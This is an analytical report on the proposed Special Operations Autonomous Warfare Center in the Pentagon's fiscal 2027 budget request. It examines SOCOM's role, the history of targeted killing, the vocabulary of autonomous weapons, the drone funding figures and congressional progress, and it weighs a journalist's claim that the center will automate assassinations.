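# The Special Operations Autonomous Warfare Center in the Pentagon's 2027 Budget Request

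## Special Operations Command and the April 2026 announcement

The Special Operations Autonomous Warfare Center is a proposed organization within the U.S. military. On April 22, 2026, the journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *Death by A.I* that the center is mentioned in the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request for fiscal 2027, which went to Congress that week. According to the article, the center will automate targeted killings, and U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) plans to make it the command's first center for AI-driven missions such as assassinations. Klippenstein found no figure for the center's initial budget, and very little else about it is public.

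The center is separate from the similarly named Autonomous Warfare Command, which U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced on April 21. *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (Stassis, 2026) describes it as a unit that will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed machines in that region.

Klippenstein's article quotes nothing about the center from the budget except its name. The prediction about targeted killing depends heavily on who would run the center, so SOCOM's work and history matter a good deal.

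### What SOCOM is

SOCOM trains, equips and oversees American special operations forces, which carry out missions that need unusual methods, equipment or training, often in hostile or politically sensitive places and often in secret. Congress ordered its creation in 1986 out of concern about the standing of these forces in defense planning, and the command began work in April 1987 at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. It is a combatant command, a joint headquarters responsible for a region or, in SOCOM's case, a function. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts its size at about 70,000 people, including some 3,500 at headquarters, which is small by Pentagon standards. In *Statement for the Record*, SOCOM's civilian overseer and its commander, Anderson and Bradley (2026), told senators that special operations forces make up three percent of the joint force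 (the armed services taken together) and receive less than two percent of the department's budget. SOCOM's annual funding is roughly the price of one aircraft carrier.

The Army supplies about half of these people, around 36,000. They include the Green Berets, who work in small teams, often alongside foreign forces, and the Rangers, a light infantry regiment used for raids. The Air Force supplies about 17,000, including the crews of specially modified aircraft. The Navy supplies about 11,000, including the SEALs, and the Marine Corps about 3,500. The Space Force added a small component in the autumn of 2026.

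SOCOM usually prepares special operations forces, and the regional combatant commanders then direct their operations through seven special operations headquarters, one each for Africa, Europe, the Middle East and so on. Under that division of labor, a SOCOM center would be more likely to develop machines and train people to use them than to order strikes. The name is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since several special operations bodies with "center" in their titles are schools, such as the Marine Raider Training Center and the Army's John F. Kennedy Special Warfare Center and School. However, one part of SOCOM does conduct operations itself.

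That part is Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which dates from 1980 and has its headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. It is a sub-unified command, a standing joint command inside a larger combatant command. The Army's Delta Force and the Navy's SEAL Team 6, which Defense One (2015) called JSOC's "special-mission units", form its core. SOCOM's yearly fact book, USSOCOM (2026), says in two sentences that JSOC prepares forces and, when directed, conducts special operations against threats to the homeland and to U.S. interests abroad. Klippenstein's reading would be much more plausible if the center were to work closely with JSOC, but no public information settles whether it will.

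SOCOM lists twelve core activities, and none is called targeted killing. The closest is direct action, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2025) defines as short strikes and other small offensive actions to seize, destroy, capture, exploit, recover or damage designated targets. The list also includes counterterrorism, defined as action directly against terrorist networks and indirect action to make regions inhospitable to them, along with reconnaissance, hostage rescue, training foreign armies and humanitarian assistance. Autonomous machines could serve most of these activities. A drone could map a coastline before a landing, for example, as well as kill a militant leader.

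SOCOM is also one of only two combatant commands with legal authority to acquire their own equipment, according to GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. A serving four-star officer holds that authority at SOCOM, whereas civilian leaders hold it in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The authority covers equipment that only special operations forces need. For example, the Air Force might buy a standard C-130 transport plane, and SOCOM would pay to fit the navigation and weapon systems that turn it into an AC-130J gunship. SOCOM can also develop a weapon from scratch if no other part of the military has one like it. It runs more than 80 unclassified acquisition programs.

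Civilian supervision of this buying is weak. The assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict is supposed to oversee SOCOM much as the secretary of the Army oversees the Army, but has no authority over acquisition. GAO found that the assistant secretary's office had too few people for the job and disagreed with SOCOM about the office's access to meetings and information on some programs. Thirteen people have held the assistant secretary post since 2017. *USSOCOM increasingly transforming into its own service, SOF Week reveals* (2026), from the trade outlet Military Embedded Systems, described a command that works more and more like a full military department, with its own acquisition system and direct ties to Congress. A new center could presumably get drones or targeting software through these channels, and might face less civilian scrutiny than an Army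 or Navy project.

SOCOM already works on autonomy. Anderson and Bradley told the senators that the command has a task force for experiments, whose exercises include pairing people with machines. They also described SOCOM as the only provider of joint forces to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the team for which the Pentagon requested most of the new drone money.

### How targeted killing became a regular task

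*Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process* (Alston, 2010) defines targeted killing as the "intentional, premeditated, and deliberate use of lethal force" by a state against a specific individual who is not in its custody. Philip Alston, a law professor, had just finished six years as the United Nations investigator of extrajudicial executions. His definition excludes executions, where the state already holds the victim, and most killing in war, where soldiers fire at whoever holds the opposing position. In looser use, the term also covers the killing of a small group that a state has singled out. Whether a targeted killing is lawful depends mainly on whether there is an armed conflict.

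The methods predate the policy. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama to depose its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who went into hiding within hours. Delta Force and SEAL Team 6 hunted him by raiding one safe house after another, questioning his associates on the spot, and using their answers to plan the next raid. Noriega surrendered in January 1990, and according to Defense One the hunt set a precedent for later missions in Afghanistan and especially Iraq. Each raid produced the intelligence for the next, so the pace of the campaign depended on how fast people could turn captured information into a new target. Much of AI's appeal in this field is that it could speed up that step.

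Before September 11, 2001, these units did not mainly hunt people. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they had repeatedly rehearsed hostage rescue and paid less attention to assaults on mud huts or walled compounds. Within several years, they and other special operations forces were pursuing militants in Iraq, Yemen, the Horn of Africa, North Africa and along the Pakistani border, and by 2015 in Syria. In 2004, the Pentagon's plan for dividing work among its commands formally made SOCOM responsible for coordinating military planning against terrorist networks worldwide and, when directed, for conducting operations against them.

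According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the campaign used cruise missiles and drone strikes as well as raids, and concentrated at first on al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders in Afghanistan and Pakistan's tribal areas before expanding to countries such as Somalia and Yemen. The CIA flew many of the drones. At his 2013 confirmation hearings to become the agency's director, John Brennan, the leading architect of its drone program, said he wanted to return the program to the military so that the CIA could go back to gathering and analyzing intelligence. Supporters hoped the move would bring more oversight and a more disciplined command culture. MERIP (2013), a publication on the Middle East, noted that military control also implied more emphasis on capture, but doubted that this would necessarily follow.

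The limits on such operations have since changed with each administration. President Trump loosened them again in 2025, giving commanders more freedom to authorize airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields and widening the range of people they may target, according to The Intercept (2025). After Trump loosened the limits in a similar way in his first term, reports of civilian casualties rose sharply in places like Somalia and Yemen.

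Klippenstein argues from this record that the center would not need a large budget, because the intelligence channels and targeting procedures already exist after two decades of strikes on enemy leaders. In his account, AI would remove the time people spend piecing information together before an attack. This is a plausible account of what SOCOM could do with the technology, but it is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon has assigned the center to do, because the same record includes plenty of work unrelated to killing named people.

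### Automation, autonomy and AI

Much of the argument over the center turns on the word "autonomous", which people use for at least three different things.

Automation means that a machine carries out a step by itself in a fixed way. With a heat-seeking missile, for example, the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile then steers itself toward the heat of the aircraft's engine.

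An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Some loitering munitions can do this. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until there is a target to attack. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. In autonomous models, the operator sets only the area and the kind of target, such as armored vehicles, and the munition searches for a match and dives on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) uses "fully autonomous weapons systems" for weapons that would select and engage targets with no human involvement.

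Artificial intelligence is a set of software techniques that need not be attached to a weapon. For example, a program can go through drone video, intercepted calls and location data and return a ranked list of possible targets. The program fires nothing, and an officer could read the list and discard it, but it may have more influence over who dies than any missile's guidance system because it determines which names and places the officer looks at. Conversely, a simple munition that homes in on one kind of signal can be autonomous with hardly any AI.

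Klippenstein treats "autonomous warfare" as a euphemism for automated killing, reasoning that "autonomous" means operating without outside control. The Pentagon uses the word much more loosely in its budget. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) (the Pentagon's name for itself since September 2025) groups autonomous and remotely operated systems, from aircraft to undersea vessels, in a single spending category. That category could include both a supply boat that steers itself and a drone flown by a remote pilot. The center's name alone therefore doesn't show which decisions its machines would make.

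Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps involved in attacking a target: noticing it, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack, choosing a weapon, firing and assessing the result. The term is common at SOCOM, which promises in its fact book to "sense and close kill chains with asymmetric man-machine teams", where "close" means complete. Software can take over any of these steps and leave the others to people, so a claim that the military has "automated" killing means little unless we know which steps it covers.

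Two other terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless the person watching it intervenes, as when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the Middle East, promised a human in the loop during the 2026 war with Iran, saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Klippenstein doubts that such promises will hold at the speed of operations and expects approval to be reduced to a click.

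### What a budget request is

The budget request that mentions the center is a proposal. Each year the president asks Congress for money for the coming fiscal year, and Congress decides how much to provide and on what conditions. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Part of the requested sum also depends on a separate law that Congress had not passed when it received the request.

The budget consists of several documents. The overview book sets out priorities and large totals for the public and legislators, and its preface describes it as one part of an extensive set of materials. The justification books break the totals down by account and program and explain, line by line, what the money is for. Some of the material is classified, and only members of Congress and staff with the right clearance can read it. Klippenstein describes the special operations budget as mostly classified.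 The documents also came out in stages. DefenseScoop (2026) reported on April 21 that the Pentagon expected to release more of them over the following days.

Creating an organization requires an order from someone with authority, then people, money and a building, which can take a long time. A mention in any of these books is not enough. For example, officials told Congress in 2025 that SOCOM had established a Space Force component, then had to clarify that it was not yet fully set up or staffed (Nieberg, 2026, *Space Force guardians will now officially serve alongside elite units*). The formal activation ceremony took place on November 2, 2026.

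Some new bodies do not need the approval of Congress. On the day of that ceremony, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that raised the standing of SOCOM's civilian overseer and gave the office a second title, the Office of Strategic Services, after the American spy and commando service of World War II. Hegseth could transfer 100 staff and $45 million without new legislation, but only Congress could make the new title official or promote the post to under secretary (Roza, 2026, *The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions*). Creating a center inside an existing command seems more like the changes Hegseth could make himself. If so, the Pentagon could set it up by internal order and would mainly need Congress to fund it.

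## What is known about the center itself

Klippenstein attributes the center's name to the budget request but cites no document, page or budget account. The name does not appear in the two discussions of SOCOM in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, or in the public lists of SOCOM's operating and research accounts. Web searches for the full name found only his article, although a more thorough search might find other pages, official or otherwise, that use it.

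### Where the name might be in the budget

The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026) gives one title and one amount for each budget line. It covers running costs such as training, fuel and civilian salaries, and includes eight SOCOM lines totaling about $10.9 billion. Their titles are broad. The largest are Theater Forces ($3.7 billion), Combat Development Activities ($2.6 billion) and Operational Support ($1.8 billion), and the smallest is Professional Development Education ($30 million). The total is only 1.3 percent higher than in 2026, so SOCOM doesn't seem to be asking for a big new organization in this part of the budget. However, a center with a staff of a few dozen could fit into almost any of these lines without noticeably changing its amount.

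The research list is similar. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $1.6 billion for SOCOM across nine lines, such as Warrior Systems and Maritime Systems. Two more lines have drones in their titles, one for the MQ-9, a large armed drone, and one for unmanned surveillance. Both had money in earlier years but have none for 2027, presumably because the work ended or moved to another line. This gives little support to the idea of a SOCOM center that develops drones on a large scale, though the money might come from elsewhere. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), for which SOCOM provides forces, appears in the same list under the Secretary of Defense, and its request is more than 30 times SOCOM's entire research budget.

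Neither list gives SOCOM any mandatory funding, the $350 billion part of the request that depends on a separate law. Any drone money the center receives under that law would probably have to come through another organization, most likely DAWG. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets aside $4.3 billion for "Force Generation", meaning the institutions, staff and exercises needed to produce people who can operate autonomous machines in large numbers. A SOCOM school for drone operators would fit that description well, but the overview does not mention one and leaves further detail on the drone program to classified documents.

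A new center may also need a building. The Department of War's list of construction planned through 2031 includes about 40 projects for SOCOM. The closest match is a $34 million robotics and unmanned systems operations facility at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Marine special operations forces have their headquarters there, so the facility is more likely to be for them than for a center that serves all of SOCOM.

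Klippenstein refers to a "budget line item". A line with the center's name would appear in lists like these unless it were classified or SOCOM planned to fund the center only as an equipment purchase. The classified line in the same operating account is large, at $24.6 billion. But it seems more likely that he found the name in one of SOCOM's justification books, in a paragraph about a broader line.

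The center's name is probably genuine, because it is specific and the article's easily checked details are correct, including the size of the whole request and the existence of Southern Command's unit. The paragraph around the name would be much more informative, because it could show which account pays for the center, how many people will work there, and whether the center is new or an existing office renamed.

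### The article's claims

Klippenstein states as fact in his headline that the center "will automate targeted killings". In the article, he predicts that the center will have been operating for years by the time the public learns what it "actually does". If the public doesn't yet know what the center does, his headline is an inference.

He bases his view mostly on SOCOM's record since 2001, and adds that SEAL Team 6 and Delta Force have been central to capturing or killing leaders in Venezuela and Iran. These operations suggest that SOCOM would welcome tools for such work, but they don't suggest that the center will supply them.

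He also quotes Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who once commanded JSOC, and finds him unusually frank about AI's future role. McChrystal compared AI to the infant Hercules, who strangled two snakes in his crib, and expected it to grow strong and become "part of almost everything we do". Despite the violent comparison, this prediction is about AI in general, so it would also cover supply, maintenance and language training.

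Better evidence comes from quarterly exercises in which, according to Klippenstein, the Pentagon has used AI for "target detection" since 2022, with people from all six military branches. The software sorts through large amounts of collected information and combines the important pieces into a possible target with a location. This kind of work slowed earlier manhunts. However, the exercises aren't specific to special operations, and the target could just as well be a missile launcher as a person.

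Some of the article points away from targeted killing. Klippenstein writes that in both Ukraine and Iran the military sees its challenge as dealing with swarms of cheap enemy weapons, such as one-way attack drones. He also describes Southern Command's unit as a way to track and destroy drug shipments, with speedboats and small submarines as the targets. Shooting down drones and hunting for cargo are both autonomous warfare in the Pentagon's sense, and neither requires a list of people to kill, although strikes on boats can kill their crews.

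He calls the center the first of its kind, by which he means SOCOM's first center for AI-driven missions. It is not the first American military body for autonomous warfare, since DAWG already existed and Stassis reported on Southern Command's unit the day before his article. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it because so much of SOCOM is secret. It also depends on his own description of the center's purpose, and would be wrong if the center turns out to be a school.

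Calling "autonomous warfare" a euphemism for automated killing is an opinion, and SOCOM's commander, Adm. Frank Bradley, uses the word "autonomous" much more broadly. Small Wars Journal, an online publication on irregular warfare, summarized a House hearing at which Rep. Jason Crow asked whether someone had decided to allow lethal autonomous drones. Bradley answered that his forces use lethal weapons with some autonomy every day and gave infrared-guided missiles as an example. When Crow asked about human involvement, Bradley replied, "There is always a human in the kill chain."

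If a heat-seeking missile counts as partly autonomous, "autonomous" covers weapons that are decades old. But Bradley's assurance is just as broad, because the human in the kill chain could be the pilot who fires that missile or a soldier who launches a munition that then finds a target by itself. The assurance therefore doesn't rule out the kind of killing that Klippenstein has in mind.

The lack of a budget figure for the center is consistent with the published lists. The center could be inexpensive because the targeting infrastructure already exists, an inference with decent support. Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026) describes Maven, a special operations tool for analyzing video and other data, as a widely used program of record, meaning it has an established place in the budget. The article also notes that SOCOM faces fewer obstacles to adopting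 AI quickly than the Army, Navy or Air Force.

On the other hand, SOCOM was still asking companies for new ideas in April. According to Nextgov, its request covered autonomous machines at sea, command-and-control technology and "scalable effects", which are weapons that a force can increase in number or intensity, such as drones' electronic jammers or lasers. So the software for finding targets seems more mature than the machines. A center built around targeting software could start cheaply with tools SOCOM already has, while a center with its own fleet of drones would need a lot of new money. The flat budget is therefore some evidence against a fleet, but not against a targeting cell or a school.

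The rest of Klippenstein's argument is about the wider military and gives no information about the center's purpose. He expects that human approval will become a formality and that Congress will not look closely, and he objects to a cut in funding for civilian harm mitigation.

### What a warfare center could do

The newest of the U.S. military's many "warfare centers," the Navy's Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, is a useful comparison. The Navy established it in Virginia on September 24, 2026, to speed up the development, integration and use of such systems at sea, according to the Navy announcement carried in Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026).

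*Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) describes the center's job as determining how the Navy will use unmanned systems in future battles. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said that it would bring "operational coherence" to the service's work on drones. The fleets would presumably do the fighting, using methods the center had worked out, although the word "employment" might suggest that the center itself will send drones into battle.

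The Air Force Special Operations Air Warfare Center, which opened at Hurlburt Field, Florida, in 2013, is a closer precedent in name. It trained aircrews, tested equipment and wrote tactics for Air Force special operations. It also included a squadron whose members went abroad to advise foreign air forces, so a warfare center can send its own people on missions. The Air Force replaced it with a wing in 2017. The names are so similar that SOCOM may have had this model in mind.

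The main possibilities for the new center would leave different traces:

| Possible function | What the center would do | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach operators and planners to use drones and AI | Courses, instructors and student numbers; money from SOCOM's education line or from Force Generation |
| Doctrine | Write procedures and collect lessons from operations | Manuals; a small staff of planners; little equipment |
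| Testing | Try out machines and software before units receive them | Engineers, test ranges and contracts for prototypes |
| Buying drones | Choose and pay for equipment that other units use | Program managers and contracting officers; a procurement line; transfers from DAWG |
| Running operations | Control drones or select targets in real missions | A place under JSOC; intelligence analysts, military lawyers and a watch floor staffed day and night |

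Training, doctrine and testing seem the most likely functions, probably in some combination, as at Hurlburt Field. They fit both SOCOM's usual job of preparing forces for other commands and the way its leaders talk about new technology. Anderson and Bradley gave their statement to the Senate six days after the article came out. In a passage that Small Wars Journal quotes, they call special operations forces a "pathfinder" that helps the whole department adopt disruptive technologies, and their most recent example is SOCOM's work for DAWG. A center that tested autonomous machines and taught others to use them would be a natural extension of that role.

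The center's main purpose is less likely to be buying drones. SOCOM already has an acquisition organization with its own legal authority, and a second one would partly duplicate it. The center could still influence purchases by deciding which drones passed its tests.

Whether the center has an operational role is harder to judge, because most of the evidence would be secret. A school usually becomes visible within months through job advertisements, contracts or an opening ceremony. The Navy publicized its center the day it was established. SOCOM does not appear to have said anything publicly about its center since April. This silence is slightly more likely if the center has a secret operational role than if it is an ordinary school, but it could also mean that the plan stalled or that SOCOM hasn't begun to carry it out.

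A training or testing center could also affect targeted killing without ordering a strike. For example, it might test and approve a program that ranks possible targets, then teach JSOC's analysts to use it. The analysts and their commanders would still choose whom to attack, but the center would have influenced which names they saw first and how much they trusted the ranking. Klippenstein's concern would then have some basis, although his headline would still be wrong about who automates what.

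### Official statements since April

Neither SOCOM nor the Pentagon seems to have confirmed, denied or explained the center since the article appeared. The Pentagon also said little about a more prominent plan, the new sub-unified command for autonomous warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress about within days of Southern Command's announcement. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, noted in May that the Pentagon had declined to clarify whether Hegseth meant Southern Command's unit.

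The same post argued that SOCOM would be the natural parent if the new command were to develop and deploy a capability, so another possibility is that the center was an early version of Hegseth's command or its first component. The timing is consistent with this, since both plans surfaced within about a week of each other, but a sub-unified command would rarely have "center" in its title. In September, Hegseth announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which could absorb the center or make it unnecessary.

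## The money requested and what Congress decides

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request, which mentions the center, totals $1.45 trillion. Most news reports give the national defense total of $1.5 trillion, which includes roughly $50 billion for other agencies, such as the Department of Energy for its nuclear weapons work. The administration asked Congress to provide almost a quarter of the Pentagon's money through a separate law, outside the yearly spending bills. Congress had not passed that law by early December 2026.

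Autonomous warfare depends on the separate law for a larger share of its funding than most of the military does. The Pentagon wants about $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, and more than 70 percent of that would come from the separate law. SOCOM's operating and research money is all in the yearly bills, so a small center could start work while most of the drone program waits for the separate law to pass.

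### Discretionary and mandatory money

The Department of War requested $1.1 trillion for 2027 in discretionary money, which Congress provides each year in appropriations bills. That is 28 percent more than in 2026. It requested another $350 billion as mandatory funding, which here means one-time sums in a reconciliation law. The Senate can pass this type of budget law by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In most discussions of the federal budget, mandatory funding refers to programs such as Social Security, which pay out under standing laws without a yearly vote. The Pentagon's 2026 budget already included $151.5 billion in reconciliation money. Counting both discretionary and mandatory money, its budget would grow by 44 percent in 2027.

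The administration split the request to fund Republican priorities separately from spending that Democrats favor, according to White House budget documents cited by Seamus Daniels, a budget analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. It also wanted to avoid matching increases for nondefense programs. Republicans can pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, but they have few votes of their own to spare.

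The largest part of the mandatory request is $113 billion for the defense industry and its supplies, including critical minerals. The second largest part is $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". Drones and drone defenses account for just over half of that, and most of the rest is $46 billion for data centers and other computing infrastructure for AI.

### SOCOM's share

SOCOM also buys equipment and builds facilities, which have usually cost a few billion dollars a year, on top of the $10.9 billion for running costs and $1.6 billion for research. Its whole budget is therefore probably around $15 billion, or one percent of the Pentagon's request. This is consistent with its leaders' figure of less than two percent.

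Advocates of more money for special operations see that percentage as proof that these forces are a bargain, given their size and SOCOM's role in testing new technology for the whole department. They can also point to the 2027 request, under which SOCOM's running costs would probably rise by less than inflation while the Pentagon's overall budget would grow by 44 percent.

The comparison makes SOCOM look somewhat better than it should, because the Army, Navy and Air Force pay for much of what special operations forces use, such as the transport planes that SOCOM converts into gunships. SOCOM could get autonomous machines the same way. Its budget is nearly flat, so it has good reason to set up the center cheaply and use drones that another part of the Pentagon has bought.

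### The drone money

The Pentagon published several totals for drones, and they overlap. The $75 billion in news reports is the sum of two categories, autonomous and remotely operated systems on one side and defenses against them on the other. Each category includes both mandatory and discretionary money (in billions of dollars):

| Category | Mandatory | Discretionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
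| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 39.2 | 14.8 | 54.0 |
| Defenses against drones | 14.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| Both | 53.6 | 21.0 | 74.6 |

The Pentagon calls the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance". It is easy to confuse with the $54.0 billion in the first row, but the two only partly overlap. Adding them would count the shared $39.2 billion twice.

The Department of War divides Drone Dominance into five parts. The largest, at $16.9 billion, would buy air, land, surface and underwater drones. The department also wants these purchases to persuade manufacturers that demand will last, so that they build more factories. Another $14.4 billion would pay for fixed and mobile defenses and large numbers of interceptors to protect more than 250 sites against drones.

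The third part is $13.5 billion for logistics. The Pentagon wants to rent storage sites and buy thousands of container-based platforms, which commercial carriers would move so that the military doesn't need its own ships and planes for the job. Short-range drones are of little use if they are stored far from the fighting, and an enemy would presumably attack the large bases where the military normally keeps its supplies.

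Another $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and connections that let machines from different manufacturers work together. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states a goal and the machines work out how to achieve it. This tasking is the part most relevant to the debate over autonomous weapons, because the goal could be to destroy every launcher in a valley as well as to photograph a harbor. The published description doesn't specify which decisions the operator would still make.

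The remaining $4.3 billion is the Force Generation money for institutions and personnel, which could help pay for the center if it is partly a school.

More than half of the Drone Dominance money would therefore go to logistics and defense against drones. This makes the program's budget a poor measure of how much the Pentagon wants to spend on automated killing, and a worse measure of spending on targeted killing. The Pentagon, drawing on lessons from recent wars, emphasizes large numbers of cheap drones, including one-way attack drones. These can kill individuals, but a campaign against a few dozen militant leaders would not need tens of thousands of them.

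The Department of War requested a separate $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets, and the related Joint Fires Network. Neither appears in the mandatory request, so the money presumably depends on the yearly bills. If the center is mainly about targeting software, as Klippenstein expects, what happens to Drone Dominance may hardly affect it.

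### DAWG's $54.6 billion

In the Pentagon's list of research programs, the request for DAWG rises from about $226 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027, roughly 240 times as much. This is more than the total for all autonomous systems, so the two figures must measure different things. DAWG's figure seems to also include defenses against drones.

The figures are consistent if DAWG's line contains all $53.6 billion of Drone Dominance plus $1 billion of discretionary money. The summary of the House defense spending bill supports this, because it shows that the House Appropriations Committee included exactly $1 billion for DAWG. About $20 billion of the $75 billion would then be outside DAWG, in the budgets of the armed services and other organizations.

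Other details suggest that a single team would not spend the whole $54.6 billion. The line is in a list of research programs, although much of the money is for buying finished machines and renting storage. Defense against small drones has its own lead organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which would presumably direct a large share of the $14.4 billion. DAWG's line looks partly like a holding account from which the Pentagon would pay other organizations, possibly including SOCOM.

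The comparison with 2026 is also misleading because the Pentagon describes Drone Dominance as a multi-year investment, so it would not spend the whole sum in 2027. If it spread the money evenly over five years, for example, DAWG would still have nearly $11 billion a year, almost 50 times its 2026 budget. The plan depends almost entirely on reconciliation.

### How the money gets through Congress

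The yearly defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets rules for the military and authorizes spending levels. It does not provide money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains, and the versions before Congress leave out the $350 billion. An NDAA could therefore restrict or forbid the center, or require the Pentagon to report on it, but could not fund it.

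The appropriations committees write the bills that provide discretionary money. They decide how much goes to each account and often include instructions about particular programs in the accompanying reports. Both chambers must then pass the same text. Most members would probably vote on the bill without knowing that it paid for a small center.

Under reconciliation, the House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution, a plan that sets the amount each committee may spend. The armed services committees then write the defense part, so the appropriations committees lose much of their usual influence over it.

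The committees put amounts and instructions for secret programs in classified annexes, which members can't discuss in public. Some details of the center could be in an annex, but its name is not secret if Klippenstein found it in the public budget.

When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps the government running at the previous year's funding level. The Pentagon began 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under a stopgap or a shutdown, according to CSIS. During a stopgap, the Pentagon can't start new programs or increase production rates unless Congress grants an exception, known as an anomaly. A stopgap also doesn't renew money from reconciliation.

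### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Congress had not finished any of the main defense bills for 2027. The House passed its NDAA on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), seven Republicans voted against it and six Democrats voted for it, after Republican leaders arranged to merge the bill later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility. Committee chairman Mike Rogers called it "a single step in a long process" and promised bipartisan work on the final text.

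The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June by 18 votes to 9, as Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported. Democrats then blocked it on the Senate floor, where an attempt to advance it on July 14 got 50 of the 60 votes needed. They objected to the war with Iran and the growth in military spending. The center does not seem to have been part of the dispute.

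The Senate bill's most prominent provision on autonomous warfare would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A four-star general would lead it, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). The command would be much larger than the center, and the provision does not include money to run the command.

The defense appropriations bill had made less progress. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in June, and the Senate committee released a draft on November 16, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Both versions would provide about $1.07 trillion, close to what the administration requested in that bill. Neither committee was willing to replace more than a small part of the mandatory drone funding.

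The House committee's $1 billion for DAWG is more than four times the group's 2026 budget but less than two percent of the request. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG, whose name it gets slightly wrong, and $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The committee spread this money across the armed services, so DAWG might not control all of its share. Neither committee's summary mentions SOCOM's center in its passages on drones.

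Senate appropriators had complained about the split request for months. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported their doubts about relying on another reconciliation bill for defense. When the committee released its draft, Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the defense subcommittee, said that deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash".

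The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that one-time money is badly suited to weapons the military wants to keep buying, because companies build factories when they expect orders year after year. One-time money had also been slow to reach companies. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's defense money to contracts and other obligations.

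These objections apply to drones as much as to missiles, but the committee had other priorities. It moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into its yearly bill, mostly for munitions, missile defense and F-35 fighters. The bill's total hardly changed, so the committee must have cut or delayed other spending.

The prospects for reconciliation were worse. In July the House passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defense, about a sixth of what the administration wanted. Drone Dominance alone would use nearly all of the $60 billion, and munitions had a stronger claim to the money after the war with Iran. The Senate postponed its vote in August. Some Republicans didn't want a fight over the bill before the midterm elections, others thought $60 billion was too little for defense, and budget hawks objected to new spending without matching cuts.

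By late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, so supporters would have to start again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* suggested that the Pentagon was probably preparing backup plans that would force it to choose between advanced weapons and cheap drones.

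The administration had also tried a third route, asking in June for $87.6 billion in emergency money, mostly to cover the war with Iran. According to CSIS, this included almost $12 billion for drones, satellites, advanced computing and other projects. Democrats opposed the request because of the war, and some asked why the Pentagon needed more when it had not yet used all its money from 2025.

The government was running on a stopgap spending bill that the House had passed on September 1 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). It was due to expire on December 11. Sen. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House wanted the next one to run until March 31 and include extra money for defense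 and for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield.

*Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on December 7, Senate leaders were still trying to combine a stopgap, the NDAA, a farm bill and several other measures in one package. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. President Trump had just repeated his call for $1.5 trillion, but *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reports that officials at a defense conference that weekend were discussing a smaller increase to rebuild munitions stocks. The Pentagon's comptroller put that need at $45 billion.

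### What the delay means for the center

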